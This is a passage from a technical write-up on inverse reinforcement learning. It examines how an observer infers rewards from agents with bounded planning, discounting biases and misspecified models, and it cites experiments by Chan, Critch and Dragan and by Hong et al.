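$$D \le \frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, this gives 400, which is far too large to be useful. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.4, it gives 2.7.

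The guarantee is compatible with the negative results of Skalse and Abate because it assumes that only one reward fits best. When the reward is an unconstrained table, potential shaping changes it without changing the likelihood, so the likelihood is flat in some directions and c is zero. The condition can fail even with a single parameter. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best action when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

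Each of their experiments had one unknown number to infer. In the grid experiments, the simulated agents slipped 30% of the time and were either short-sighted or too confident of their control. In a lunar landing game, the unknown number was the position of the landing pad, and the researchers trained a network to imitate ten people. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers blended more of the imitated behaviour into the observer's model, the estimated position became steadily more accurate. This is good evidence that a better model of people can make the inferred reward more accurate when the reward has few unknowns. It provides little evidence about rewards with thousands of free values, where the pessimistic theorems apply.

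### Mistakes as evidence

Correctly modelling an agent's limited planning can prevent errors, and it can also let an observer learn more than it would from an agent that plans fully. Suppose two agents pass the silver coin, and both always choose the best action they can see. The one that plans fully walks past whether the coin is worth 1 or −1, so the observer can't infer the coin's value from its behaviour. The one that looks two actions ahead takes the coin if it is worth 1 and leaves it if it is worth −1, so an observer who knows about the short horizon learns the value from one action. Planning over the short horizon also takes less computation, since with six actions available at each step there are 36 sequences of two actions and 7,776 of five.

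Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, find the same effect in larger problems. They simulated several kinds of bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time, such as the discounting, the transition probabilities or the maximum. They ran exact Bayesian inference with the correct model of each bias. In 20 random MDPs with ten states and 64 possible rewards, every kind of bias except the one modelled on loss aversion had some setting at which the agent's behaviour revealed more about the reward than a perfect planner's did. They also prove that in some problems a perfect planner's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward while a Boltzmann-rational agent's reveals everything.

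One test used a simulated driver who had to merge between two cars, with four possible rewards. The observer's score was the average negative log probability it gave the true reward, so lower was better and guessing would score 1.39. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the observer scored 1.38, almost no better than guessing, because the driver merged in much the same way under every reward. When the driver planned three steps ahead, the observer scored 0.69, because the driver swerved off the road to overtake if its reward put enough weight on speed, and merged otherwise.

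The gain depends on the observer having the right model of the agent. When Chan and colleagues gave the observer a Boltzmann model of an agent with some other bias, inference was often so poor that the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the prior. In one grid, a short-sighted agent went to a small reward because it couldn't see a larger one further away. The Boltzmann observer concluded that the two rewards were similar. This is the same error as the estimate of 2.97 for the silver coin.

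An observer who assumed the right kind of bias often did better than one who assumed the Boltzmann model, even when the assumed strength of the bias was wrong. An observer who confused a short horizon with heavy discounting also did better, since both make the agent neglect later rewards.

An agent's limits make its behaviour more informative when they make it respond differently to the rewards the observer is trying to tell apart, but they don't always do this. The agent that looks two actions ahead reveals nothing about the gold coin, because it never considers the coin. At extreme settings, many of the biases in the random MDPs made inference worse than it was for a perfect planner.

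People also have biases, such as hyperbolic discounting, that a short horizon or random noise describes poorly. A hyperbolic discounter values a reward d steps away at its full value divided by 1 + kd. With k = 1, an agent five steps from the silver coin values it at 0.17 and the gold coin, four steps further on, at 0.30, so it plans to get the gold. Once it is beside the silver coin, the values are 1 and 0.60, and it takes the silver. With ordinary discounting at γ = 0.9, the gold coin is always worth 1.97 times as much as the silver one, so a Boltzmann observer has to treat every such reversal as a random mistake.

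Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), infer an agent's bias and preferences together. According to Armstrong and Mindermann's summary of their findings, repeated mistakes caused by such a bias mislead an observer who assumes noisy rationality. Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), show that even with the correct discounting model, the behaviour of agents that discount non-exponentially generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward to determine the optimal policy.

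If the observer is unsure only about how far ahead the agent looks, considering several possibilities can take very little extra computation. When value iteration starts from zero, each sweep extends the horizon by one action. An observer who already runs 66 sweeps for each candidate reward can save the values of the visited states after each sweep and use them to score 66 possible horizons without any more planning. The observer would still need to see the agent in situations where different horizons lead to different behaviour, such as when someone removes the gold coin.
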